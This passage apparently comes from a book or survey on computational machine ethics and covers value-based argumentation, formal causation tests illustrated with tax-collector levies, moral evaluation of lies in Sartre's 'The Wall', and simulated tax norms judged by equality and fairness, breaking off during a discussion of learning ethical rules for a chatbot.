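In the 2007 version, the label depends only on the states before and after. This is too little for the collectors. If either of them levies alone, the household ends up with 70 coins, but only A's own levy fills A's quota. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2018), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, let the label depend on the joint action too, which gives:

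| A | B | Household | A's quota | Subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 100 | = | = |
| levies | waits | 70 | + | = |
| waits | levies | 70 | = | = |
| levies | levies | 40 | + | − |

The same change lets theft and taxation have different labels even if they lead to identical balances. The labels still don't show the size of a change, so a fall from 100 coins to 40 and a fall from 100 to 10 both count as −.

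An agent can use the labels to argue for an action. In the 2007 scheme, agent i should take part in joint action j because it leads from the present state to one where a desired new fact holds, and this promotes one of the agent's values. Others can challenge the argument with seventeen "critical questions". Sixteen come from earlier work, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value. The seventeenth, needed because of joint actions, is whether the other agent is sure to do its part. Collector A can argue that his levy fills his quota and leaves the household with enough, but the argument only works if B waits.

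To answer that question, A would have to predict B's choice, which depends on B's beliefs and values. Assuming that everyone maximises their own gain doesn't help much. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. In a review of 37 papers, proposers offered 40 percent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers.

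Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore argue for an action by considering all the joint actions that contain it, each with a probability. The agent has to estimate how likely the others' choices are but not why they make them. Suppose A gives filling his quota a weight of 1 and the household's loss of subsistence a weight of −3, and B levies with probability p. A's levy then has an expected value of

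(1 − p) · 1 + p · (1 − 3) = 1 − 3p.

Waiting is worth 0, so A should levy only if he thinks the probability that B will levy is below one third. With more than two possible outcomes, the method assumes the worst one occurs whenever the desired one does not, which gives a lower bound.

The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty collectors who can each levy or wait have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint actions. But if each levy is 3 coins, the household is affected only by how many collectors levy. It falls below 50 coins if at least 17 do, so a collector considering a levy needs to estimate only the probability that at least 16 others will levy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon group joint actions by their outcomes in this way. Their example is tax avoidance, which does little damage to public services until too many people do it.

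### Three levies and the "but for" test

After the fact, a judge may ask who caused the shortage. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. It works for two levies, since dropping either would have left the household with 70 coins. Now suppose a third collector, C, also takes 30 coins at the same time:

| Levies | Coins left | Enough? |
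|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | no |
| any two | 40 | no |
| any one | 70 | yes |

Dropping any one of the three levies still leaves the household only 40 coins, so no levy passes the test. The household is worse off than before, but each collector can now say that his levy made no difference to whether it had enough. If one agent had imposed all three levies, the do-no-harm test for plans would have revealed the harm by skipping two of them. With three agents, the same method shows that any two levies together made the difference, but not whether any single collector was a cause.

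Sarmiento and colleagues use the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to bring about the result. A's and B's levies are together sufficient for a shortage, but neither is sufficient alone, so A's levy is a necessary element of that set. The same reasoning applies to the other two levies, so all three are causes.

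Their action language has no numbers, so the shortage needs a condition written with "and" and "or". Let a, b and c mean that the collectors A, B and C have taken their coins. The shortage is an event that happens automatically as soon as this formula is true:

(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

Its effect is that the household is hungry. For a formula of this kind, an earlier event is a direct cause if

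- at least one of the alternatives, such as a ∧ b, is true at the time in question;
- the event made one of the facts in that alternative true;
- that fact was not true already;
- it stayed true until the time in question.

A's levy meets all four conditions through the alternative a ∧ b. The levies are therefore direct causes of the formula's truth, and they count as "actual causes" of the shortage because the formula triggers it. The definition traces causes backwards from the hunger. The direct cause of the hunger is the shortage, so the levies that triggered the shortage count as causes of the hunger too.

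The results depend on timing, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss:

| Case | Pass the "but for" test | Causes under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| A and B levy at once | A, B | A, B |
| A, B and C levy at once | none | A, B, C |
| A, B and C levy on successive days | none | A, B |
| A levies and refunds the coins, then B and C levy | B, C | B, C |

In the third case, the household was already short when C arrived. Sarmiento and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which waste from either of two factories is enough to deprive a village of drinking water. If both factories start production at the same time, both are causes, but if one starts a few hours earlier, that factory is the only cause.

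C's levy did make things worse by reducing the household from 40 coins to 10. The program can't represent this because "hungry" is either true or false. The modeller could add a second harm, "starving", for a household with fewer than 20 coins. Starvation would require a ∧ b ∧ c, so each of the three levies would be a cause of it and would also pass the "but for" test. Much of the dispute about C therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes the harm.

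The refund in the last row resembles another example from Sarmiento and colleagues, an electric circuit with three parallel switches. Someone opens the first switch before anyone turns on the power, and a person strapped into the circuit then gets a shock through the other two. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski would still count the first switch's original closed position as a cause of the shock. Sarmiento and colleagues reject this because that switch played no part in it.

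Definitions in the style of Halpern and Pearl, the dominant approach, keep the "but for" test but first alter or fix some of the other events. If we imagine that B's levy never happened, A's levy makes the difference between 40 coins and 70. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this makes causation depend on imagined situations, some of which break the laws of the model. They add that choosing which alterations to allow resembles a policy decision. They want a purely factual account of causes that leaves blame for later. Wright likewise separates whether the conduct caused the harm from whether it was wrongful and whether other causes reduce the person's liability. All three collectors caused the shortage, but a court could excuse one who had no way of knowing about the others.

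### The definition in ASP

Three rules do much of the work in the ASP version, shown here with shorter variable names:

```
direct_ness(o(E,T),h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E,F,T).
direct_ness(X,h(L,T+1)) :- direct_ness(X,h(L,T)),
                           inertia(h(L,T),h(L,T+1)).
direct_ness(X,h(G,T))   :- direct_ness(X,h(P,T)),
                           r_hh(h(P,T),h(G,T)).
```

Here `o(E,T)` means that event E occurs at time T, and `h(F,T)` means that F holds at time T. Under the first rule, an event is a direct cause of any fact it makes true. Under the second, the event remains a cause for as long as the fact persists. The third rule passes causes from a part of a formula to the whole, using `r_hh` to link the part to the whole. If the formula contains "or", `r_hh` links only the alternatives that are true at that moment to the whole.

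The second rule applies to single facts, not to whole formulas. Suppose A and B levy, and then C levies just as A refunds his coins. The household has 40 coins both before and after, so the formula for a shortage stays true throughout. If causes persisted as long as the formula stayed true, A's levy would still count as a cause of the shortage after his refund. Because causes persist only with single facts, the program now outputs B and C as the causes.

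Further rules trace chains of events, such as a levy leading to a shortage and then to hunger. Sarmiento and colleagues proved that the program finds exactly the causes that meet the definition, provided that the formula is a list of alternatives with no redundant ones.

### Omissions

Suppose a steward can give the household 50 coins, which would be enough even after three levies, but does nothing. The modeller adds "and the steward has not helped" to each alternative in the formula for a shortage. This makes the absence of help a condition for the shortage, but it doesn't make the steward a cause. Under the definition, the relevant event is the one that made "the steward has not helped" true, and it was true from the start. The program therefore attributes it to an artificial event before the story begins, which stands for everything earlier.

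Adding an action called `refuse` does not solve this if its only effect is that the steward has not helped, since an event can't cause a fact that already holds. The modeller has to introduce a new fact, such as "the steward has refused", and make the shortage depend on it, so that the refusal is a cause. A steward who forgot to help would still not count as causing the shortage, unless forgetting were an event too.

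If the steward does help, the program can find the cause of the help, but it has no relation between the help and the shortage that didn't happen. In 2018, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia gave one of the first definitions of causation for action languages, and they included such a relation, called "prevent". Sarmiento and colleagues plan to extend it to their own language, where it must handle simultaneous events and conditions that contain "or". They consider it indispensable for ethics, because judging an agent should take into account whether the agent could have averted a harm.

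Berreby and colleagues also distinguish stronger causal relations from weaker ones. The definition used for the levies covers only strong relations, and a chain of these, traced back from the outcome, stops at a voluntary action. If a minister persuaded the collectors to impose the levies, the collectors would therefore count as causes but the minister would not. Sarmiento and colleagues use euthanasia and assisted suicide to illustrate why causal relations of different strengths are needed.

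### Acting without knowing the situation

A causal account leaves out what the agent could have known. If each of the three collectors believes that he is the only one, each expects to leave the household with 70 coins, but it is left with 10. A program that judges the levy by the expected balance will reach a different verdict from one that judges it by the real balance.

An agent may also know that it lacks information. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use transition systems to study Hal, the diabetic who could take his neighbour Carla's insulin. Hal has no time to buy any himself, but anyone who has money can replace Carla's insulin before she needs it. Hal knows whether he has money but not whether Carla does. The values are each person's life and each person's freedom, which here means having money. In their account, morality requires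 treating Hal and Carla equally and ranking life above freedom.

| Hal has money | Carla has money | If Hal knew all the facts | Given what Hal knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | he should not take the insulin | taking it is excusable |
| no | yes | he should take it | taking it is excusable |
| yes | no | he should take it and compensate Carla | he should take it and compensate her |
| yes | yes | he should take it, and may compensate her | he should take it and compensate her |

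In the first row, taking the insulin would save Hal's life but end Carla's, and his life doesn't matter more than hers. But Hal can't tell whether he is in this row or the second, where Carla can buy more. To be sure of not wronging her, he would have to let himself die even in the second row, putting her money above his life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think this is too much to ask, so they call taking the insulin excusable, even though it is not morally correct in the first row.

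When Hal has money, he can avoid the risk by paying. If he doesn't pay, Carla will die in one of the two situations he can't tell apart. An action may therefore be optional given all the facts but required of someone who doesn't know them.

### Lies in Sartre's "The Wall"

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" (1939), Pablo Ibbieta is confident but mistaken about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo is an anarchist prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, and his Falangist interrogators want to find Ramon. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simplified version in which Pablo lies twice, saying first that Ramon is in Madrid and then that he is in the cemetery. Ramon happens to be in the cemetery, and the Falangists kill him.

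The program classifies a statement by comparing it with the speaker's beliefs and with the facts:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

Madrid is an objective lie and the cemetery an erroneous one. To find the effects of each answer, the program applies one set of causal rules to two sets of facts, Pablo's beliefs and the real situation. These differ in two ways:

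| | Pablo's beliefs | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ramon is | his family's house | the cemetery |
| Whether the Falangists would find "Madrid" credible | yes | no |

The rules themselves are simple. If the Falangists find an answer credible, they search the place. If Ramon is there, they kill him. If he isn't, they harm Pablo for lying, unless he has escaped in the meantime, which he can do only while they are searching in distant Madrid. They also harm him for refusing to answer or for telling them something they don't believe. A killing has a utility of −4 and a harm −3. The totals work out as follows:

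| Pablo's answer | By his beliefs | By the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Family's house | −4 (Ramon dies) | −3 (Pablo harmed) |
| Cemetery | −3 (Pablo harmed) | −4 (Ramon dies) |
| Madrid, planning to escape | 0 | −3 (Pablo harmed) |
| Silence | −3 (Pablo harmed) | −3 (Pablo harmed) |

Given the facts, the honest answer would have saved Ramon. A similar point arises in the dispute between Benjamin Constant and Immanuel Kant over whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Constant argued in 1796 that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that the murderer has lost this right. Kant replied in 1797 that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. He added that a liar is answerable for the harm that follows, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true.

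Icard and colleagues turn the dispute into several tests. The deontological test absolutely forbids enabling a killing and saying what one believes to be false. Two versions of what they call principialism also forbid enabling a killing but allow exceptions to honesty. One allows Pablo to lie to a murderer, and the other allows him to lie if he expects honesty to have worse consequences. The consequentialist tests select the decision with the highest total, calculated from either Pablo's beliefs or the facts.

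| Test | "Madrid" | "Cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | rejects | rejects |
| Principle: a murderer has no right to the truth | accepts | accepts |
| Principle: honesty would be worse | accepts | accepts |
| Expected consequences | accepts, with the escape | rejects |
| Actual consequences | accepts | rejects |

These verdicts apply to whole decisions, in which Pablo can also stay silent or escape. Icard and colleagues also judge each of the four types of statement separately, assuming Pablo has no better alternative. The expected-consequences test then accepts both lies, while the deontological test rejects every statement, because an honest answer would enable a killing and a lie would be dishonest. Silence breaks neither deontological rule, so Pablo can avoid the dilemma by staying silent, though he would suffer for it.

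Some of the verdicts depend on a one-point difference between the two utilities. If a harm to Pablo counted as −5, he would expect the cemetery lie to be worse than honesty, and the second principle would no longer excuse it. Judged by what actually happens, though, the lie would become the best option, because Ramon dies but Pablo is spared.

Kant's claim that Pablo is answerable for the death involves both causation and belief. Under the NESS test, the cemetery lie is a cause of the killing, because it led the Falangists to search the cemetery, where Ramon was. Pablo did not expect this, so the tests that use his beliefs do not count the death against him. Only the test of actual consequences does, and under that test he would also have been to blame if he had answered honestly and Ramon had stayed at home.

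### Changing the facts but not the rules

Icard and colleagues make two variants of the story by changing only its facts. In one, the Falangists do find Madrid credible, so they leave and Pablo escapes. Both lies still satisfy both principles, but only Madrid passes the test of expected consequences. This last verdict is the same as in the original story, because Pablo already believed there that Madrid was credible. Madrid now scores 0 on actual consequences as well, so it is the single best answer on both tests of consequences.

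In the other variant, a good friend asks Pablo where Ramon is, and Pablo again says "the cemetery". The friend is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The modeller deletes only the fact `murderer(q)`, where q is the person asking. The principle about murderers now forbids the lie, because the friend has not lost the right to the truth. The principle about consequences still permits it, because Pablo expects honesty to lead to Ramon's death. The lie still fails the deontological test.

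The variant separates Constant's principle from a judgement about consequences, as intended, but its result depends heavily on one label. The friend intends to kill Ramon, and Constant might well have said that this is enough to lose the right to the truth. In the program, the friend keeps that right only because the program checks for `murderer(q)` and not for what the friend plans to do.

The program evaluates one decision-maker at a time. It models the Falangists' searches and killings as automatic events, so it can't evaluate whether they acted wrongly or divide responsibility between them and Pablo. It represents beliefs about facts but not beliefs about other people's beliefs. It classifies a statement as dishonest whenever the speaker doesn't believe it, even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

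The model cannot represent a speaker who is unsure, because it treats anything missing from his beliefs as something he considers false. If Pablo had no idea where Ramon was and named the cemetery at random, the program would classify his guess as a lie. One remedy would be to treat him like Hal, listing every place where he thinks Ramon might be and checking what his answer would lead to in each case.

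## Judging tax rules by their outcomes in a simulated society

When the sheriff taxes Prince John, he applies a rule that somebody else wrote. The rule fixes who pays, how much, and what happens to the money, and it applies to everyone year after year. One collection shows little about whether the rule is good. A 20 percent levy takes 20 coins from a man with 100 whether the money feeds the poor or pays for a banquet. Montes and Sierra therefore judge such a rule by simulating a society that lives under it and grading the result.

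### How a norm changes an effect

A tax rule can leave the precondition of an action alone and change its effect. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who has savings M and receives a salary S. Without a tax, the new savings are

M′ = M + S.

Under a norm that taxes income at rate t, the same payment has the effect

M′ = M + S(1 − t).

With savings of 50 coins, a salary of 30 and a tax of 20 percent, payday adds 24 coins, so the savings rise to 74 instead of 80. In the style of the coin program, the rule would be:

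```
coins(X,M+S*(100-R)/100,T+1) :-
    coins(X,M,T), salary(X,S,T), rate(R).
```

The rate is a separate fact, such as `rate(20)`, so a legislator can change it without rewriting the action. Montes and Sierra call a norm with adjustable numbers a parametric norm.

Neither formula records where the other 6 coins go. If the state contains only the employee's savings, every tax looks like a pure loss, so judging the rule fairly requires a state that also includes whoever receives the money.

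The salary example comes from Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*. They measure how well a norm serves a value by averaging the change in preference over every step of every possible history. Barez and Torr apply this measure to a self-driving car. The norm "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety because the car starts safe and stays safe, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a car that is never in danger gets a neutral score because the measure only counts change. Montes and Sierra avoid this by grading the final state of each history.

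### Measuring alignment

Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the variables that describe the state of the society.
2. Write the norms, with a range for each parameter.
3. Define each value as a function of the state.
4. Search for the parameters that give the highest alignment.

A normative system N is a set of norms with a number filled in for every parameter. The function for a value v assigns each state a grade f_v(s) between −1, which means that the state strongly opposes the value, and +1, which means that it strongly promotes it. The alignment of N with v is

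Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v(out(P_N)) ].

Here P_N is a random history of the society under N, out(P_N) is its last state, and E is the expected value. The program estimates the expected value by simulating 500 ten-round histories and averaging their grades.

Harm that the rules repair before the simulation ends doesn't count, as with the plan tests that look only at the final state. Montes and Sierra mention that one could grade every state along the way and take the average or the minimum.

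### The tax society

The society has 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. The program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five brackets of 40, from the poorest (bracket 1) to the richest (bracket 5). Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to skip every payment. Four norms govern each round:

| Norm | Parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | a tax rate on wealth for each bracket | 0–100% |
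| Redistribution | each bracket's share of the common fund, split equally among its members | 0–100%, adding up to 100% |
| Detection | the probability of catching an evader | 0–50% |
| Fine | what a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0–100% |

The taxes and fines go into the common fund, which grows by 5 percent before the program pays all of it back to the agents, including evaders. The upper limit on detection represents how hard it is to enforce tax law. No agent pays more than it has. Montes and Sierra (2021) introduced this limit in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* to keep agents out of debt.

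The two values are equality and fairness. Equality depends on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything:

f_eq = 1 − 2·GI, where GI = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Here xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average wealth. "Fairness" has a narrow meaning, namely that evaders end up poor. If p is the proportion of evaders in bracket 1, then

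f_fair = 2p − 1.

One can work out the grades of the untaxed society without a simulation. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of one third, which gives an equality grade of about 0.33. A fifth of the evaders should start in the poorest fifth of the population, which gives a fairness grade of −0.6. The measured grades are 0.34 and −0.59.

### One round by hand

An invented example with three agents shows how the norms interact. Paul has 10 coins, Robin has 40 and Prince John has 100, and each is in his own bracket. Everyone's tax rate is 20 percent, each bracket receives a third of the fund, and Prince John is an evader. Like the tax, the fine for evasion is a percentage of wealth.

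If nobody catches the prince, Paul pays 2 coins and Robin 8. The fund of 10 grows to 10.5 and pays 3.5 to each man, including the prince. If the collector catches him and the fine is 40 percent, he pays 60 coins, 20 in tax and 40 as the fine. The fund is then 70, grows to 73.5 and pays out 24.5 each. With a fine of 80 percent, he owes all 100 of his coins, and each man receives 38.5.

| | Paul | Robin | Prince John | Gini | Equality | Fairness |
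|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Not caught | 11.5 | 35.5 | 103.5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −1 |
| Caught, 40% fine | 32.5 | 56.5 | 64.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | −1 |
| Caught, 80% fine | 46.5 | 70.5 | 38.5 | 0.14 | 0.73 | +1 |

If the probability of detection is one half, the 40 percent fine gives an expected equality after one round of 0.45, halfway between 0.18 and 0.72, and an expected fairness of −1. The 80 percent fine gives an expected equality of 0.46 and an expected fairness of 0. Doubling the fine therefore barely changes equality but greatly increases fairness, because the prince changes places with Paul at the bottom.

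### The best rules found

Montes and Sierra's simulated society has twelve parameters, too many to try every combination, so they use a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random normative systems, mixes the parameters of those that score well, and repeats this for up to 500 generations. Running all 500 generations would simulate about 25 million histories. The program stops early if a system scores above 0.9, so the "optimal" rules for equality and fairness are very good but not necessarily the best possible.

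They ran four searches. Two aimed to improve alignment with a single value. The third aimed to increase the product of the two alignment scores, with the sign adjusted so that the result is negative unless both scores are good. The fourth aimed to raise whichever score was lower.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, brackets 1–5 (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
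| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Detection | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

An equality of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, so almost everyone has the same wealth. A fairness of 0.93 means that about 96 percent of the evaders finish in the poorest bracket.

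The equality rules tax all brackets at fairly similar rates. The rich still pay more coins because they have more, and everyone gets back a roughly equal amount. Higher taxes on the rich would not necessarily make the society more equal, since a rule that moved too much money would just reverse who is rich and who is poor.

The fairness rules instead tax the top two brackets heavily, because evaders who escape detection rise into them. Much of the money goes to the middle bracket, where most people are honest. Bracket 1 pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it cannot move back up.

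This also hurts honest people. Bracket 1 always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are honest. Under the fairness rules, each of them gets one twenty-first of what a member of the middle bracket gets. The fairness function doesn't measure this because it only counts evaders.

### Which norm does the work

To see how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. One introduces the norms one at a time, notes how much the alignment changes when a given norm arrives, and averages this change over all possible orders. For four norms there are 24 orders. The formula groups together the orders in which the same norms come first:

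φᵢ(v) = Σ over N′ ⊆ N∖{nᵢ} of [ |N′|! (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ Algn(N′ ∪ {nᵢ}, v) − Algn(N′, v) ]

N′ is the set of norms in force before norm nᵢ is added. The program switches a norm off by setting its parameters to baseline values: no taxes, a fifth of the fund for each bracket, no detection and no fines. With all four norms off, nobody's wealth changes.

| Norm | Equality rules, for equality | Fairness rules, for fairness |
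|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The sums equal the improvement over the untaxed society: 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61 for equality and 0.93 + 0.59 = 1.52 for fairness.

In their 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra infer from the first column that inequality falls when the tax is collected, before the money is paid back. That can't be right when rates are nearly the same for everyone. If all three men in the small example pay 20 percent, they have 8, 32 and 80 coins left, and the Gini index is still 0.40. It falls to 0.32 only when each man receives a refund of 10.5 coins. Redistribution gets a low Shapley value, 0.03, because its baseline is already an equal payout. That value measures the difference between shares of 20, 22, 19, 26 and 13 percent and shares of 20 percent each, so it can't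 be used to judge whether refunds matter.

A Shapley value of zero can also be misleading when a norm's gains and losses cancel out. For the rules tuned to the product of the two values, collection scores 0.00, although the society could hardly work the same way without it. In that system and the one tuned for fairness, adding a norm sometimes lowers the alignment. A tax without detection probably lowers it, since evaders keep their money and still share in the refunds.

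### Rules tuned for one value and judged by another

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the equality rules, but to degree 0.60 under the fairness rules. The 2021 paper concludes that pursuing equality harms fairness, but that pursuing fairness is reasonably good for equality. Sierra repeats this conclusion in a 2025 keynote talk, *Machines that now what matters*.

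It looks different when one compares the scores with the untaxed society:

| | Untaxed | Under the rules for the other value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.59 | −0.28 | +0.31 |
| Equality | 0.34 | 0.60 | +0.26 |

Each set of rules improves the other value by a similar amount. The equality rules still leave fairness low, with only 36 percent of evaders in the poorest bracket, but they don't make it worse than having no rules.

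The search that raised the lower of the two alignments reached 0.74 for both values. In the resulting society, one group had more than 50 coins each and the other had less, and all the evaders were in the poorer group. The rules this search found have the highest fine of the four sets and tie for the highest detection rate. The product rules have a lower detection rate and a lower fine but score higher on fairness, so harsher punishment alone does not explain the fairness scores.

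### Stating a norm's support for a value or measuring it

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose norms without simulation. The user supplies a list of candidate norms, a ranking of values, and a number between −1 and 1 for how far each norm supports each value. The program then selects the best set of norms that don't conflict with or repeat one another. It can also take costs and a budget into account.

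In their example, an airport has to choose rules for border control. Letting everyone cross freely scores +1 for free movement and −1 for safety. Each of four obligations, such as registering a passport or filling in a form, scores −1 and +1. The society ranks free movement above safety, so safety gets a weight of ε₂ and free movement a larger weight of ε₁ + ε₂. The value of each norm is then:

- free crossing: (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁
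- any of the obligations: −(ε₁ + ε₂) + ε₂ = −ε₁

Free crossing alone is the best choice by this arithmetic. Serramia and colleagues instead report two equally good solutions, free crossing combined with a form for locals only or for visitors only. Each combination totals zero. Their answer follows if one counts the values a norm promotes but not those it demotes. The combinations are possible because Serramia and colleagues marked free crossing as incompatible with a form for everyone, but not with a form for one group.

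Montes and Sierra object that the support numbers enter the program without further justification. They think a norm's support for a value should be determined empirically, by looking at what the norm brings about. Their own simulation does not support two assumptions that a modeller might well have made, that equality needs a much higher rate for the richest bracket and that fairness depends mainly on fines. Adding up a separate number for each norm also misses interactions, such as the tax that helps evaders unless someone enforces it.

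Stated support also has advantages. It is fast enough for very long lists of norms. The program took about six or seven seconds for 1,000 norms and under four minutes for 5,000 in most of the tests with values. Serramia and colleagues suggest using it for a French website on which citizens had made 1,411 proposals for laws. It also suits norms whose value lies in the act itself. Their example is wearing dark clothes to a funeral, which promotes respect. Mourners show respect by wearing the clothes, so it is hard to think of a later state of the world that would measure it.

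Measuring outcomes doesn't remove the modeller's judgement either. It moves the judgement into the function that defines the value. Sierra and colleagues show how much depends on this function with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players gain 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gains 9 and the other nothing. They compare no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. One player always cooperates and judges the taxes, while the other plays at random:

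| What the first player wants | Ranking of the taxes |
|---|---|
| a smaller gap, relative to the larger total | progressive first, the others tied |
| a smaller gap, if his own gain is no lower | all tied |
| a higher gain of his own, if equality is no lower | all tied |
| a higher gain of his own, whatever the gap | no tax, then flat, then progressive |

The flat tax ties with no tax in the first row because it reduces both totals in the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues present all four as possible readings of "equality", although the last is plain self-interest.

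The Gini index does not measure how much wealth people have. It stays the same if everyone's wealth falls by half, and a society in which each person has one coin gets a perfect score. The modeller would need a third value, such as welfare, to detect the poverty.

The results also depend on how the agents behave. In the tax society, evaders always try to evade and everyone else always pays, so a fine takes money from evaders but deters nobody. Nobody starts hiding wealth or stops paying in response to a rate of 72 percent. In the three-man example, if Robin also evaded and neither evader was caught, the fund would consist of Paul's 2 coins. Montes and Sierra left out such decisions to keep the example simple, and they expect the best rules to depend on the mix of agents. Their method would allow agents who respond to the rules, but the published tax rates are evidence only about a society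 where people behave the same way whatever the rules are.

For tax rates, measuring outcomes is still the better approach, because a rate's effects depend on the other norms and are hard to guess. It also makes the modeller's judgement easier to examine. A critic who disagrees with the formula for equality can change it and rerun the search. If the modeller instead states how strongly each norm supports each value, they have to defend a separate number for every pair.

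### Several values and mixed populations

A government and its citizens may want different things from a tax. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) adapts the tax society to this case with a program called NOVA. The government values equality. The poorest bracket wants a low tax rate, the third wants fairness, the fourth wants to gain from the fund, and the richest wants a large share of total wealth. The second bracket has no value of its own, which lets the researchers see how the others' values affect it.

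NOVA looks for the Pareto front rather than combining these values into one score. The Pareto front is the set of rules where improving the outcome for one value would worsen it for another. The citizens then vote on which of these rules to adopt, so the trade-off between values isn't decided until the vote, whereas the product used by Montes and Sierra fixes it in advance.

The reported results are less convincing. With equality and fairness as the only values, the chosen rules score 0.86 and 0.80, both higher than the 0.74 that Montes and Sierra reached. But the detection rate is 92 percent, although the model limits it to 50, and the brackets' shares of the fund add up to 276 percent instead of 100. Unless the program rescales these figures, the two societies are not comparable. In the version with five values, the winning rules tax the poorest bracket at 71 percent, the highest rate of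 all, even though that bracket wanted only a low rate. The voting procedure may be the cause. As Riad and colleagues describe it, each citizen picks a parameter at random and votes for the rules that give that parameter the highest value, so someone who cares about the tax rate would vote for a higher one.

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new kind of agent that evaluates norms itself. Each agent would have its own definition of a value such as equality and a threshold for how much of it is enough. It would work out the effects of a proposed norm by formal reasoning or simulation. The agents would then agree on common norms by voting, arguing or negotiating. The paper does not include a working system.

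In the 2025 keynote, Sierra presents the original method as a loop in which the designer examines the Shapley values and the compatibility of the values, revises the norms and searches again. The talk also describes irrigation communities near Valencia, where 84 farmers approved written water-sharing rules in 1435. Farmers take water in turn, which makes it easy to see who breaks the rules, and sanctions are rare, at 0.8 percent. Unlike the agents in the tax society, the people there respond to the rules and to one another. Sierra's open questions include how to model incentives with norms and how to assess the impact of changing a norm.

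## Filling in an encoding and checking it

Every method described so far starts from an existing encoding. To write one for a tax office, somebody must decide who counts as poor, which effects of a tax to list and how many penalty points a wrongful levy deserves. The modeller can take this information from experts and written codes, from cases that people have judged, or from a language model. Each source introduces mistakes, and the checks below find different kinds.

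### Experts and codes of conduct

Dyoub and colleagues wanted to build a customer-service chatbot on companies' codes of conduct, but found the codes too abstract. A code may require honesty and empathy without giving the intermediate rules that connect "be honest" to a particular answer about a particular product. Similarly, nobody can derive from "tax fairly" that people with fewer than 10 coins are exempt. Experts can write some of the missing rules, but they can't foresee every situation.

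Some parts of an encoding are also hard for people to write. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes JUNO, a program for a smart home that can turn on lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the house. One of its moral tests, based on Kant, needs a list of goals for each action. Users found this list difficult to write because they had to follow chains of causes through the whole model. They therefore give JUNO only the goals of the system, such as "the residents are safe", and the program works out which actions cause them.

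The right label can also depend on context. In JUNO's example, being able to see is worth 10 points by default but nothing at night. The program stores a default encoding and a set of changes, each with a condition such as "night". If two contexts can hold at once, they must not give the same fact different values. Suppose a tax office rated a household's loss at −5 during a famine and −1 during a siege. A famine can happen during a siege, so the modeller would have to settle the conflict in advance.

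### Rules learned from judged cases

Dyoub and colleagues fill the gaps in a code with inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules to fit labelled examples. A trainer types in a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and a verdict on the answer. The first four cases go as follows:

| Case | The answer | Trainer's label | Learned rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
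| 1 | calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | unethical | every answer is unethical |
| 2 | has supporting evidence | not unethical | an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence |
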